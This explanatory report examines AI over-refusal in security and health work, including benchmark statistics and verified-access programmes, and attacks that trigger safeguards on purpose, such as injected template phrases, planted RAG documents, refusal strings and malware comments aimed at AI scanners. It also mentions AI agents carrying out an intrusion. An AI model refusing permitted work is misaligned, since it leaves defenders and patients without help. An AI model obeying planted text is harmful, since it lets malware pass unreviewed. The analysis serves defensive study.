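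For Anthropic's models, the type of task mattered as well as the target. They refused 84% of requests to design enzymes based on benign human proteins but only 10% of requests to predict such proteins' structures. They refused nearly every borderline prompt except those asking for computer code to process data on dangerous organisms, about two-thirds of which they answered. The refusals seem to depend on how directly someone could act on the answer; a filter that reacts only to the names of organisms would not produce this pattern. Directness is a better guide to harm than vocabulary, but relying on it still blocks many requests about ordinary medicine.

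Weidener and colleagues judge that 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals cite safety policy, which suggests that the service uses a few standard responses and perhaps a separate filter. The benchmark therefore tests Anthropic's service as researchers use it and can't show what the model would do by itself. The difference hardly matters in an automated workflow, because a refusal from either the model or a filter ends the job.

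### Why one refusal rate can misrank models

A model's overall refusal rate doesn't show whether it refuses the right prompts. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that refuses every harmful prompt and no others has a refusal rate of 50%, and so does a model that refuses half of all prompts at random.

Weidener and colleagues subtract each model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts, which gives a measure called Youden's J. Kimi has the highest overall refusal rate but a J of only 4 points, because it refuses almost everything. Grok ranks seventh by overall refusal rate but has the highest J, at 79 points, compared with 67 for Opus 4.5.

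Youden's J gives equal weight to the rates of misses and wrongful refusals. If one request in a thousand is harmful, this treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Suppose the dual-use prompts stand for the harmful requests. At that rate, in 100,000 requests, Opus 4.5 would stop about 18 more harmful ones than Grok and wrongly refuse about 29,900 more harmless ones. Opus would then be the better choice if a miss is more than about 1,600 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which is plausible for a pandemic but hard to believe for most lesser harms.

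More fundamentally, many dual-use prompts may deserve an answer. Weidener and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts' legitimate research framing, and a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin could become an antidote. If the plainly harmful prompts replace the dual-use ones in the formula, Gemini's J rises from 13 to 92 points and Nemotron's from 6 to 89, both well above Opus 4.5, which stays at 67. The ranking therefore depends on whether a safe model should refuse to help with an antidote, which can't be determined by counting refusals. The second ranking also uses only 15 harmful prompts.

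On RefusalBench, Opus 4.7 refused 77% of benign prompts, up from 33% for Opus 4.5, while both versions refused every dual-use and every plainly harmful prompt. The newer version is therefore worse on this test, however one weighs refusing benign requests against answering harmful ones. It might still be better at stopping disguised attacks, but RefusalBench doesn't include any, so evidence for the stricter setting has to come from tests that do.

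Refusal rates also don't show how many of the remaining replies are incomplete. Gemini refused 17% of dual-use prompts but answered only 16% in full. Most of its other replies gave part of the answer with caveats. Nine of the 18 leading models often replied this way, though only a third of their partial answers cited a safety concern. The rest may have been incomplete for other reasons, such as the model not knowing the missing information.

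### Health questions and content moderation

Models also refuse harmless questions about health. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 31,920 harmless health prompts close to the boundary of what a model should answer, on subjects such as self-harm and medical misinformation. Models built for safety often refused up to 80% of the prompts in the hardest group, while models specialized for medicine often sacrificed safety for usefulness.

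Large leading models such as GPT-5 refused more often than some smaller ones. Sharma and colleagues had found the opposite for Anthropic's classifiers, where larger versions wrongly flagged fewer chemistry questions at the same resistance to attack. A larger model can probably distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones better, but its developers may still make it cautious. The 80% also depends on how an automated process with human checks labeled the prompts. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a deliberately ambiguous question about self-harm is harmless.

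Hu's moderation test measures how often models wrongly flag harmless items and how often they miss harmful ones. It uses about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. Even models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Gemma-2-9B was right on 83% of items and GPT-4.1 mini on 85%. At these error rates, among 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful, Gemma would wrongly flag about 2,700 and miss 7 or 8, while GPT-4.1 mini would wrongly flag about 560 and miss 25.

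Hu also measured the effect of having people review the half of the items on which a model was least confident. The average error rate on the other half was 15%, compared with 26% for all items. In a batch of 1,000, the 500 items sent to reviewers would contain about 185 of the 260 errors, whereas a random 500 would contain about 130. Confidence therefore helps identify which cases need human review, even when the stated probabilities are too high. But people would have to review half of all items without making any mistakes, and about 75 errors would still get through. That may suit a small forum but not a service with heavy traffic.

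### Contrasting examples

One remedy is to keep the model from associating alarming words with refusal. Yuan, Nie and colleagues pair many of their safe prompts with unsafe ones that differ as little as possible, such as strangling Christmas lights and strangling a person. They use the pairs for testing, but developers can train on similar pairs. If a developer adds 980 harmless requests containing "kill" to the earlier training set, the word appears equally often in harmful and harmless requests, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

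Developers can also directly reward good behaviour on harmless prompts. The method in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages two scores for each reply to a harmless prompt, one for helpfulness and one for not refusing. Without the helpfulness score, a model could earn the reward with an empty reply that never says "I can't".

Models now score near the maximum on the old benchmarks, which suggests that this kind of training has reduced refusals caused by misleading words, although some models may have seen the public prompts before. Changes made after training are less certain to help. Yuan, Nie and colleagues tried three on four Llama models: telling the model to ignore the trigger word, rephrasing the prompt, and shifting the model's attention to other words. The models answered more of the safe prompts, but the team warns that such fixes may also weaken protection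 against unsafe ones.

### Partial answers

Contrasting examples cannot help when a harmless user and a dangerous one send the same words. For these cases, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give *safe completions*, replies that help as much as possible while leaving out dangerous detail. During training, a language model scores each reply's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores.

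Suppose three replies to the fireworks question are scored for helpfulness and safety. Full instructions might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that withholds the electrical values but points to the relevant standards and manufacturers' data might get 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5. Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe safety violation, and a bare refusal gets little reward.

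To test the method, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. Each version answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, four times per prompt. The version with safe completions broke OpenAI's policy less often on dual-use prompts and about as often on benign and malicious ones. Among replies that followed the policy, that version's were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale on malicious ones.

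This is good evidence that the method reduces dangerous answers without making the model less helpful by OpenAI's measure, but weaker evidence that people get what they asked for. The scale gives 2 points for general safety advice and 3 for useful alternatives, so GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question could score well without any of the figures the user wanted. A licensed display operator would have got those figures from o3. GPT-5 was also among the models that refused many harmless health questions in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so this training did not eliminate over-refusal.

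### One question under three policies

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues note that OpenAI lets its models describe car thieves' methods only in broad terms. If people ask a chatbot how thieves steal cars with keyless entry, the developer could have it answer in full, refuse, or give an overview. In an overview, the chatbot might explain that thieves relay the signal from a key inside the house and recommend a pouch that blocks the signal, without naming the equipment or settings thieves use.

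Suppose a wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm, giving a thief full instructions does 2,000, and giving a thief the overview does 20, since much of it is common knowledge. Car owners need only the overview, but security engineers need the detail, so for them an overview is as bad as a refusal. The table shows the total harm for two groups of users.

| Policy | Public chatbot: 990 owners, 8 engineers, 2 thieves | Tool for security firms: 10 owners, 988 engineers, 2 thieves |
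|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Refuse | 998 | 998 |
| Give an overview | 48 | 1,028 |

On the public chatbot, giving an overview is about twenty times better than refusing. On the specialist tool, it is slightly worse than refusing, because it helps almost no legitimate users and still gives the thieves some information. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever specialists need the same detail that makes an answer dangerous. Partial answers therefore help least in dense conditions. Full answers would become the best policy on the specialist tool only if the tool could keep out more than three-quarters of the thieves, for example by checking users' identities.

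### Asking questions and explaining rules

A model could also ask what the user is trying to do. That works well when the ambiguity is accidental, as when someone writes "how do I kill it?" about a computer process, but not against a car thief, who can lie about owning the car.

Context that anyone can invent can have a large effect on whether a model refuses. Weidener and colleagues repeated 36 of their prompts with four other versions of the background instructions that a developer gives a model. Refusal rates moved by at most 7 percentage points for the two models from Anthropic, and by 27 to 87 for the three from other companies. A model that responds strongly to context can help an honest researcher who explains the work, but it will also help a dishonest one who copies the explanation, whereas Anthropic's models refuse both.

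Models also have to keep track of the context they are given. Yuan, Nie and colleagues set up 30 scenarios, such as an ethics course or a fantasy game, each with 20 prompts that were safe in that context. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of the prompts on average, while DeepSeek-R1 fully answered more than 60%. Some of those refusals may be due to the test's design, because after the first turn the models received only their latest few replies, without the original description of the scenario.

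OpenAI has gradually moved from listing what to refuse toward explaining why. Its Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the February 2025 version as covering every reason for refusing a request. That version told models to follow instructions except in categories that require "refusal or extra caution". By October 2025, the phrase had changed to "refusal or safe completion".

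The October 29, 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec starts from five values, including minimizing harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. So the new Spec keeps some fixed refusals and leaves the rest to the model's judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), welcomes its advice to seek clarification or offer safer alternatives when a request is unclear.

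In principle, a model that knows why a rule exists should handle unfamiliar cases better. If it knows that a rule against explaining how to make weapons exists to prevent injuries, it should not refuse a harmless translation exercise because it contains the word "bomb". But there is no evidence yet that the new Spec reduces over-refusal. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models do not fully follow the document and that it is still exploring ways to train them on the document's principles. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. The fireworks requests also show that knowing a rule is not enough. In its reasoning, o3 cited the weapons policy when it refused the blunt request, but it failed to apply the policy to the same request in technical language.

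### Whether safety and helpfulness must trade off

A model with fixed suspicion scores faces an unavoidable trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Plotting its refusal rates on both kinds of request at every threshold gives a curve, and changing the threshold only moves the model along that curve. A better model has a different curve, refusing fewer harmless requests for the same refusal rate on harmful ones.

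The four models that Yuan, Nie and colleagues tested fit the correlation in OR-Bench. DeepSeek-R1 refused about 4% of safe prompts and 81% of unsafe ones, while Qwen2-VL refused about 27% and 91%. The correlation is often taken as evidence that making a model safer makes it less helpful, but it can appear simply because some developers are more cautious than others, and it does not show that every model faces the same tradeoff.

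The RefusalBench results show that some models are better than others at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. Nemotron and Mistral Large 3 both refused 0.4% of benign prompts, but Nemotron refused 89% of the plainly harmful ones and Mistral about 1%. Opus 4.5 refused far fewer benign prompts than Kimi and slightly more dual-use ones. These gaps could not be so large if every model faced the same tradeoff between the two kinds of error, refusing benign prompts and answering harmful ones. A developer whose model is far from the best available tradeoff can reduce both at once.

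A drop in over-refusal is evidence of such an improvement only if the model still refuses as many harmful requests as before. Safe completions add a reply of intermediate risk, which a curve based only on answering or refusing leaves out. In the keyless-entry example, that reply nearly eliminates the trade-off for car owners but leaves it in place for engineers.

Better training cannot help a model tell an engineer from a thief when both send identical messages. Unless the service has other information about them, any model that helps the engineer must accept the risk of helping the thief too.

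## Security defenders blocked by safeguards, and access by verified identity

In computer security, honest and dishonest users routinely send the same messages. An attacker may write an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, to break into a system, while a defender writes the same code to test whether the flaw is dangerous and whether a fix works. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that confirming a flaw is dangerous is almost impossible without trying to reproduce it.

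Defenders also have to handle attackers' material. Someone investigating a break-in shows the model the intruder's real commands and malware. A filter that recognizes these as an attack wrongly treats the investigator as an attacker.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, an intruder broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software and run code on one of its machines. From there the intruder collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters (groups of linked computers) over a weekend. AI agents carried out the whole attack in many thousands of separate actions.

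Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to separate real warnings from noise, detected the break-in. The team then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, in order to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the work required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

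The team switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. The company estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside Hugging Face's systems. The company advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

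A filter's low average false positive rate doesn't help with a job like this, because so much of the log was real attack code. But these refusals may have been avoidable, since the team wanted a timeline and a list of stolen credentials, which would have given most attackers little they could use. A safeguard that checked the answer instead of the input, as OpenAI's safe completions are meant to do, might have allowed much of the work. It would not help a defender who needs a working exploit, because the exploit itself is dangerous.

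### Refusals at a student competition

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured refusals on 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The three models tested refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive or vague answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three date from 2024, so these rates may be far from those of current models and their filters.

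The models refused system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a computer) most often, at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis, at 34.3%. They refused no log analysis. Hugging Face's job was also log analysis, so the type of task doesn't reliably predict what today's services will block once the logs contain working exploits.

The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. But these percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained such words, and that those prompts accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals, alarming words and claims of authority did little better than chance (an AUROC of 0.57), while a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning did much better (0.83). The models apparently reacted to how close a prompt's meaning was to an attack, which a defender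 can't always change by choosing milder words.

Students who said they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to distrust such claims because jailbreaks often include them. However, the claims were not assigned at random, and students may have mentioned their authority mainly when their requests sounded dangerous, which would explain the higher refusal rate. The most striking result, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a claim of authority and alarming words, seems to rest on only about ten prompts.

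A follow-up test is more convincing because it compares the same tasks. When the researchers rephrased refused prompts to remove the claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But a model's answers can vary between attempts, so some of the refused prompts might have succeeded on a second try unchanged. Resubmitting them without edits would show how much of the drop came from chance.

### Newer figures from OpenAI

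OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often four set-ups completed advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, has a Blue tier that covers general-purpose models and a Red tier that adds models OpenAI trained for security work.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
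|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI says Blue access removes the filters around Sol. Removing them raised completions by only half a percentage point, so nearly all of these refusals came from the model's own training. Defenders whom OpenAI had vetted for Blue got almost no extra help with such requests. Blue may make more difference for malware analysis and other everyday work, which this test was not designed to measure.

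The 95% is not comparable with the competition results because OpenAI chose much riskier requests. One example is a request for a complete tool that gets around a Mac's password protections and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. A security tester or a thief might need that tool, so a high completion rate is good only if the people asking are who they claim to be.

### Verified access as a change of base rate

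Attackers can easily claim authority in a prompt, and such a claim can even count against an honest user. About 6% of the students' prompts contained one. If 20% of attackers' prompts do, a claim more than triples the odds that a request is malicious. A passport or company registration is harder to fake, so it can lower those odds. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's shift in April toward verifying users and away from restricting what models can do.

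Suppose that a service receives 10,000 requests a day for working exploits, 500 of them malicious, and that helping an attacker does 200 times as much harm as refusing an honest user. An identity check approves the senders of 90% of honest requests and 2% of malicious ones.

| Policy | Malicious requests answered | Honest requests refused | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 500 | 0 | 100,000 |
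| Refuse everyone | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Answer approved users only | 10 | 950 | 2,950 |

Before the identity check, 5% of requests are malicious. Among approved users, the share is 10 in 8,560, or about 0.1%. Given the harm assumed for each kind of error, Elkan's rule is to refuse when the probability of malice is above about 0.5%. The service should therefore refuse a request from an anonymous user but answer the same request from an approved one, even though the filter is no better at classifying text.

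Verification also raises the share of malicious requests among the remaining users. Of the 1,440 requests from people without approval, 490 (34%) are malicious. The better the check works, the stronger the case for strictness toward everyone outside the programme, including honest researchers who can't prove who they are.

The benefit is also easily lost. If the check approved 10% of the malicious requests, the service would answer 50 of them a day and the total harm would be 10,950, more than if it refused everyone. One stolen account that sends 40 malicious requests a day would have the same effect.

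More dangerous models need stricter checks. If helping an attacker were 2,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the ten malicious requests would make approved access worse than refusing everyone. To avoid that, the check could let through no more than four a day. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain because an impostor who passes the check looks like an honest user until something goes wrong. Even correctly verifying someone's identity doesn't rule out misuse, since a genuine security tester can attack a system without its owner's permission.

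### The current programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI both divide their programmes into tiers. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with those OpenAI publishes for Daybreak.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | Decision within about two days |
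| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 users; two-week target, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 users; review with the US government, no target time |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | Organizations and individuals | Standard safeguards on the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
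| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, 2026, shows why a company would add a further check inside its strictest tier. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical", up from "High" for its previous security model. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first, because of concern that it could strengthen attacks if misused.

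One drawback of this access is the wait. Even a two-day review can be too slow during an attack, since the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several clusters in a weekend. Approval therefore mainly helps defenders who applied before the emergency, and some people only learn that the programme exists when a safeguard blocks them. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code refused to explain how a worm that targets Claude Code steals credentials, and gave a link to the verification programme.

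Applicants also give up some privacy. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse, although organizations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption. Hugging Face valued that no attacker data or credentials left its systems. Verified access might have ended the refusals, but it would not have kept that material on Hugging Face's systems.

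Independent researchers cannot apply for either company's exploit-writing tier. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the legal environment an applicant operates in, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Both companies limit ordinary membership to internal work, so a firm that protects other businesses needs further approval. These restrictions probably lower the share of malicious users, but they apply to whole groups whose members may be mostly honest.

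To guard against stolen accounts, OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also lets a customer's software connect only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys for its lowest tier on December 15, 2026. Each measure makes a stolen credential less useful but creates more work for the customer's staff.

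Approved users still get refusals. Anthropic warns its members to expect some blocks on permitted work, and InternetUA reports complaints that, even after verification, the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. This unpredictability can be worse for an automated workflow than a firm rule, because nobody knows in advance which step will fail.

### Removing the knowledge instead

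Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that the model itself would contain less information about such attacks.

An identity check would be pointless on a model that anyone can download, because users run it on their own machines and can remove any filter. Missing knowledge at least stays missing until somebody puts it back, and it produces no refusals for defenders to argue with. But defenders also need to understand attacks, and Moonshot can't restore the missing knowledge for vetted users only. A model that analyses malware incorrectly may do more damage than one that refuses, because after a refusal the defender at least knows to look elsewhere.

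Attackers can also try to undo the removal. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that people can strip the safety training from open-weight models and train them further for attacks. For a hosted model, verified access is more precise than removal because it can withhold an ability from unverified users without taking it from defenders. Removal makes more sense for a developer that intends to release the model's weights.

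### Whether attackers bear any of the cost

In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the term for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. Bianco argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose an open-weight model with few restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, or strip the safety training from another one. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because its business includes hosting open-weight models, but most organizations lack that experience. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready.

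TechTarget describes an alliance of 15 vendors that has proposed a design that lets a security team switch to another model when the first refuses. At the threat-detection firm ExtraHop, engineers asked AI agents to investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw, and many models refused. Most completed the job once the engineers left out the flaw's name and described the suspicious network behaviour step by step, though one major model refused every version. A patient attacker could reword a request in the same way, so these blocks may have delayed honest users without stopping many attackers.

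Some security researchers would run models locally even if hosted models never refused their requests, because they want to keep their work secret. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the security company Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his colleagues look for flaws and write exploits on local systems so that the material never leaves their control. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars.

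Developers defend broad blocking by arguing that their best models have abilities that attackers cannot get elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that defenders need these abilities, but warns that reducing safeguards increases the risks of both misuse and misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend). The Hugging Face break-in is an example of misalignment. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and Bianco notes that the company had removed their model's safeguards for a test. The incident is good evidence that filters can obstruct an investigation, but it doesn't show which models criminals choose.

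Blocking achieves more when the best blocked model is further ahead of the best unrestricted one. In Elkan's rule, the harm of answering an attacker should include only what the attacker could not have done with a free alternative. If an open-weight model would write the same exploit, that harm is close to zero, and refusing a defender hinders their work for almost no benefit. If only the newest hosted model could write it, the harm may be very large. Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Saxe puts them a few months behind, and concludes that companies should make security abilities widely available in hosted models while monitoring for abuse and responding quickly.

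A few months can still matter, since GPT-6 Cyber wrote more than five times as many Linux exploits as a model that OpenAI had released in June. If defenders can use such a model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable, a temporary block on everyone else is valuable. The block is harmful if it also keeps out the people who maintain the software. When the US government restricted Fable 5, about 100 security researchers argued in an open letter that the ban took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*.

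Broad blocking looks hardest to justify for tasks that open-weight models already do well. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read Hugging Face's logs, so blocking that work on a hosted model withheld little from attackers. Blocking is much easier to justify for writing exploits with a model like GPT-6 Cyber, provided that defenders who need access can get approval in time.

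## Attackers who set off safeguards on purpose

A developer can measure how often a safeguard is triggered by mistake and plan for that rate. The plan fails when someone triggers the safeguard on purpose. The team of twenty reviewers in the earlier budget example can clear 1,920 flags a day, so it can handle the flags if its monitor wrongly flags 1,000 of the day's ten million actions. Suppose an attacker who knows what triggers the monitor sends 1,000 more harmless actions, and the monitor flags almost all of them. These actions make up only 0.01% of the traffic, but they push the team past its limit, even though the monitor is just as accurate on everyone else's actions.

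Attackers set off safeguards on purpose for three reasons. Some want to deny a service to other people. Some want to hide something, such as malware in a file that an AI scanner then refuses to read. Others want to exhaust the people who review alarms or approve requests, until those people approve something dangerous or stop looking. The attacker's aim matters for defence, because a system that blocks everything suspicious frustrates an attacker who is hiding malware but helps one who wants to deny service.

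### Denying service to others

Most research on attacking safeguards looks for ways to get harmful content past them. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released October 2024) instead examines attacks that cause false positives, in which a safeguard flags safe content. In the main scenario, a user's chat software wraps every request in a stored template. An attacker adds a short phrase to that template, either by breaking into the user's computer or by tricking the user into installing a doctored template. Every request the user sends then contains the phrase when it reaches the safeguard.

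Phrases of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, an open-weight filter from Meta, block over 97% of harmless requests. Researchers found the phrases by studying the filter's internal parameters. GPT-4o's parameters are secret, and the phrases never made it block more than 16%. Newer filters were not always more resistant. When the phrase was inserted at a random place in the request, the original Llama Guard blocked 54% of requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 84%.

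Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences against jailbreaks. Both weakened the attack, but some versions left the filter catching less than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocking more than 10% of harmless ones. An attacker who can edit files on someone's computer has many other ways to cause trouble, but this one has the advantage that the victim sees ordinary refusals and blames the safeguard.

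Planting a document takes much less access, because many AI systems answer a question by first retrieving relevant documents, often from sources that anyone can add to, such as reviews or forum posts. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, June 2024) showed that one planted document could stop such a system from answering a chosen question. A business owner might do this to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary. The planted documents blocked between 28% and 73% of targeted questions, depending on the model and data, and were never retrieved for unrelated questions. In some cases the system refused on safety grounds, and in others it said it lacked information. Models with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark tended to be easier to block, presumably because the benchmark rewards reluctance to answer.

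Newer models resist crude versions of this attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, tested an older method that plants an openly malicious demand. It blocked about 70% of questions on Llama 3 8B but at most 6% on GPT-5.2. Their own method plants a document that makes the subject of the question seem risky to discuss, and it blocked 68.5% to 94.5% of questions on GPT-5.2. Models can learn to ignore an out-of-place demand, but an apparent reason for caution is harder to ignore because safety training teaches them to respect such reasons. The attacker has to guess the question and write a document for it, so the method is better suited to suppressing answers on one subject than to shutting down a whole service.

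A safeguard can also have a trigger that works every time. Anthropic published a test string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who got the string into a document or a shared chat could stop Claude too. If the software kept the string in the conversation history, every later turn also failed. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) describes an AI agent whose session ended each time it fetched its own Wikipedia talk page, where someone had left the string. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026.

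### Hiding malware behind a refusal

Security teams increasingly ask a language model whether a suspicious file is dangerous, so malware authors have begun adding text to their files to influence the model's answer. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the practice to a script from January 2025 with a comment assuring AI readers that it only generated prime numbers. At least four other groups or individuals copied the comment word for word. The comment was meant to make the model judge the file safe, but in 2026 some attackers began trying to stop the model from reaching any verdict.

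In June, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected packages on npm and PyPI, two public libraries of software that programmers install and reuse. SecurityWeek counted 471 malicious files across the affected packages. OSV's public vulnerability record *Malicious code in ppkt2synergy (PyPI)* (2026) reports that one package stole passwords, keys and cloud credentials. It also notes that another package in the campaign contained text about weapons of mass destruction, meant to make AI models refuse. The text was in a comment, which computers skip when they run the code.

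David Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave one such file to several models. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, reports these results:

| Model and how Cohen used it | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every set-up tried | Blocked |
| Gemini, through its developer interface | Blocked |
| Gemini, in its chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Identified the malware and the planted text |

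The two results for Gemini suggest that the outcome depended more on the filter around the model than on the model's ability. In some blocked cases, Cohen saw the model start to describe the suspicious code before the filter deleted the answer. The test used a single file, and companies adjust their filters often, so the table is a poor guide to which product is safest now.

In August, the security company ESET reported a similar trick, which it named GuardBreaker, in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The script, designed to download further malware, contained a comment requesting help with a nuclear weapon, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse before it reached the working code. ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually targets transport and energy, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*.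 ESET does not claim that the trick worked.

Some evidence suggests that such tricks often fail. In spring 2026, Guzmán Lorenzo, in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, added legal threats, weapons-related text and other nonfunctional passages to harmless code. In all seven tests, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the passages as irrelevant or manipulative and carried on. This conflicts with Cohen's results for Claude, but the planted text was different, the surrounding code was harmless, and Anthropic may have changed its filters in between. Fetterman studied 84 malware samples containing text meant to make AI analysts refuse the task or to persuade them that the code was clean. The best techniques swayed the outcome in only about 35% of test runs, but adding a comment takes an attacker almost no effort.

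Malware can also provoke a refusal without any planted text. When Guzmán Lorenzo added functions that worked like real malware, Opus 4.6 refused in all three repeated tests. Hugging Face's investigators also got refusals when they submitted real attack logs. But Guzmán Lorenzo counted replies containing words such as "malware" or "do not run" as refusals, so some of them may have been correct warnings. A scanner would have caught those files only if it passed on the model's wording instead of just recording "refused".

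### Exhausting reviewers

Many companies ask employees to approve each login on their phones. An attacker with a stolen password can send the request over and over. An intruder got into Uber's systems this way in September 2022 when, according to the company, a contractor eventually accepted one of the repeated requests. If a user has a 1% chance of wrongly approving any single request, the chance of at least one approval is 39% after fifty requests and 63% after a hundred. Fatigue from repeated requests may make the real chances higher.

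A common remedy is to make the user type a number shown on the login screen. Someone who taps "approve" out of habit cannot enter the number, because it is on the attacker's screen. An attacker can still phone the user, pose as technical support and read the number out.

Attackers can flood intrusion detectors in the same way. In 2001 a program called Stick generated network traffic that matched the published rules of Snort, a free intrusion detector, and made Snort raise alarms about attacks that were not happening. The traffic did not belong to any real connection, so Snort's developers made Snort check for one before raising an alarm. This stopped the simplest floods, but attackers who opened real connections could still cause false alarms more slowly.

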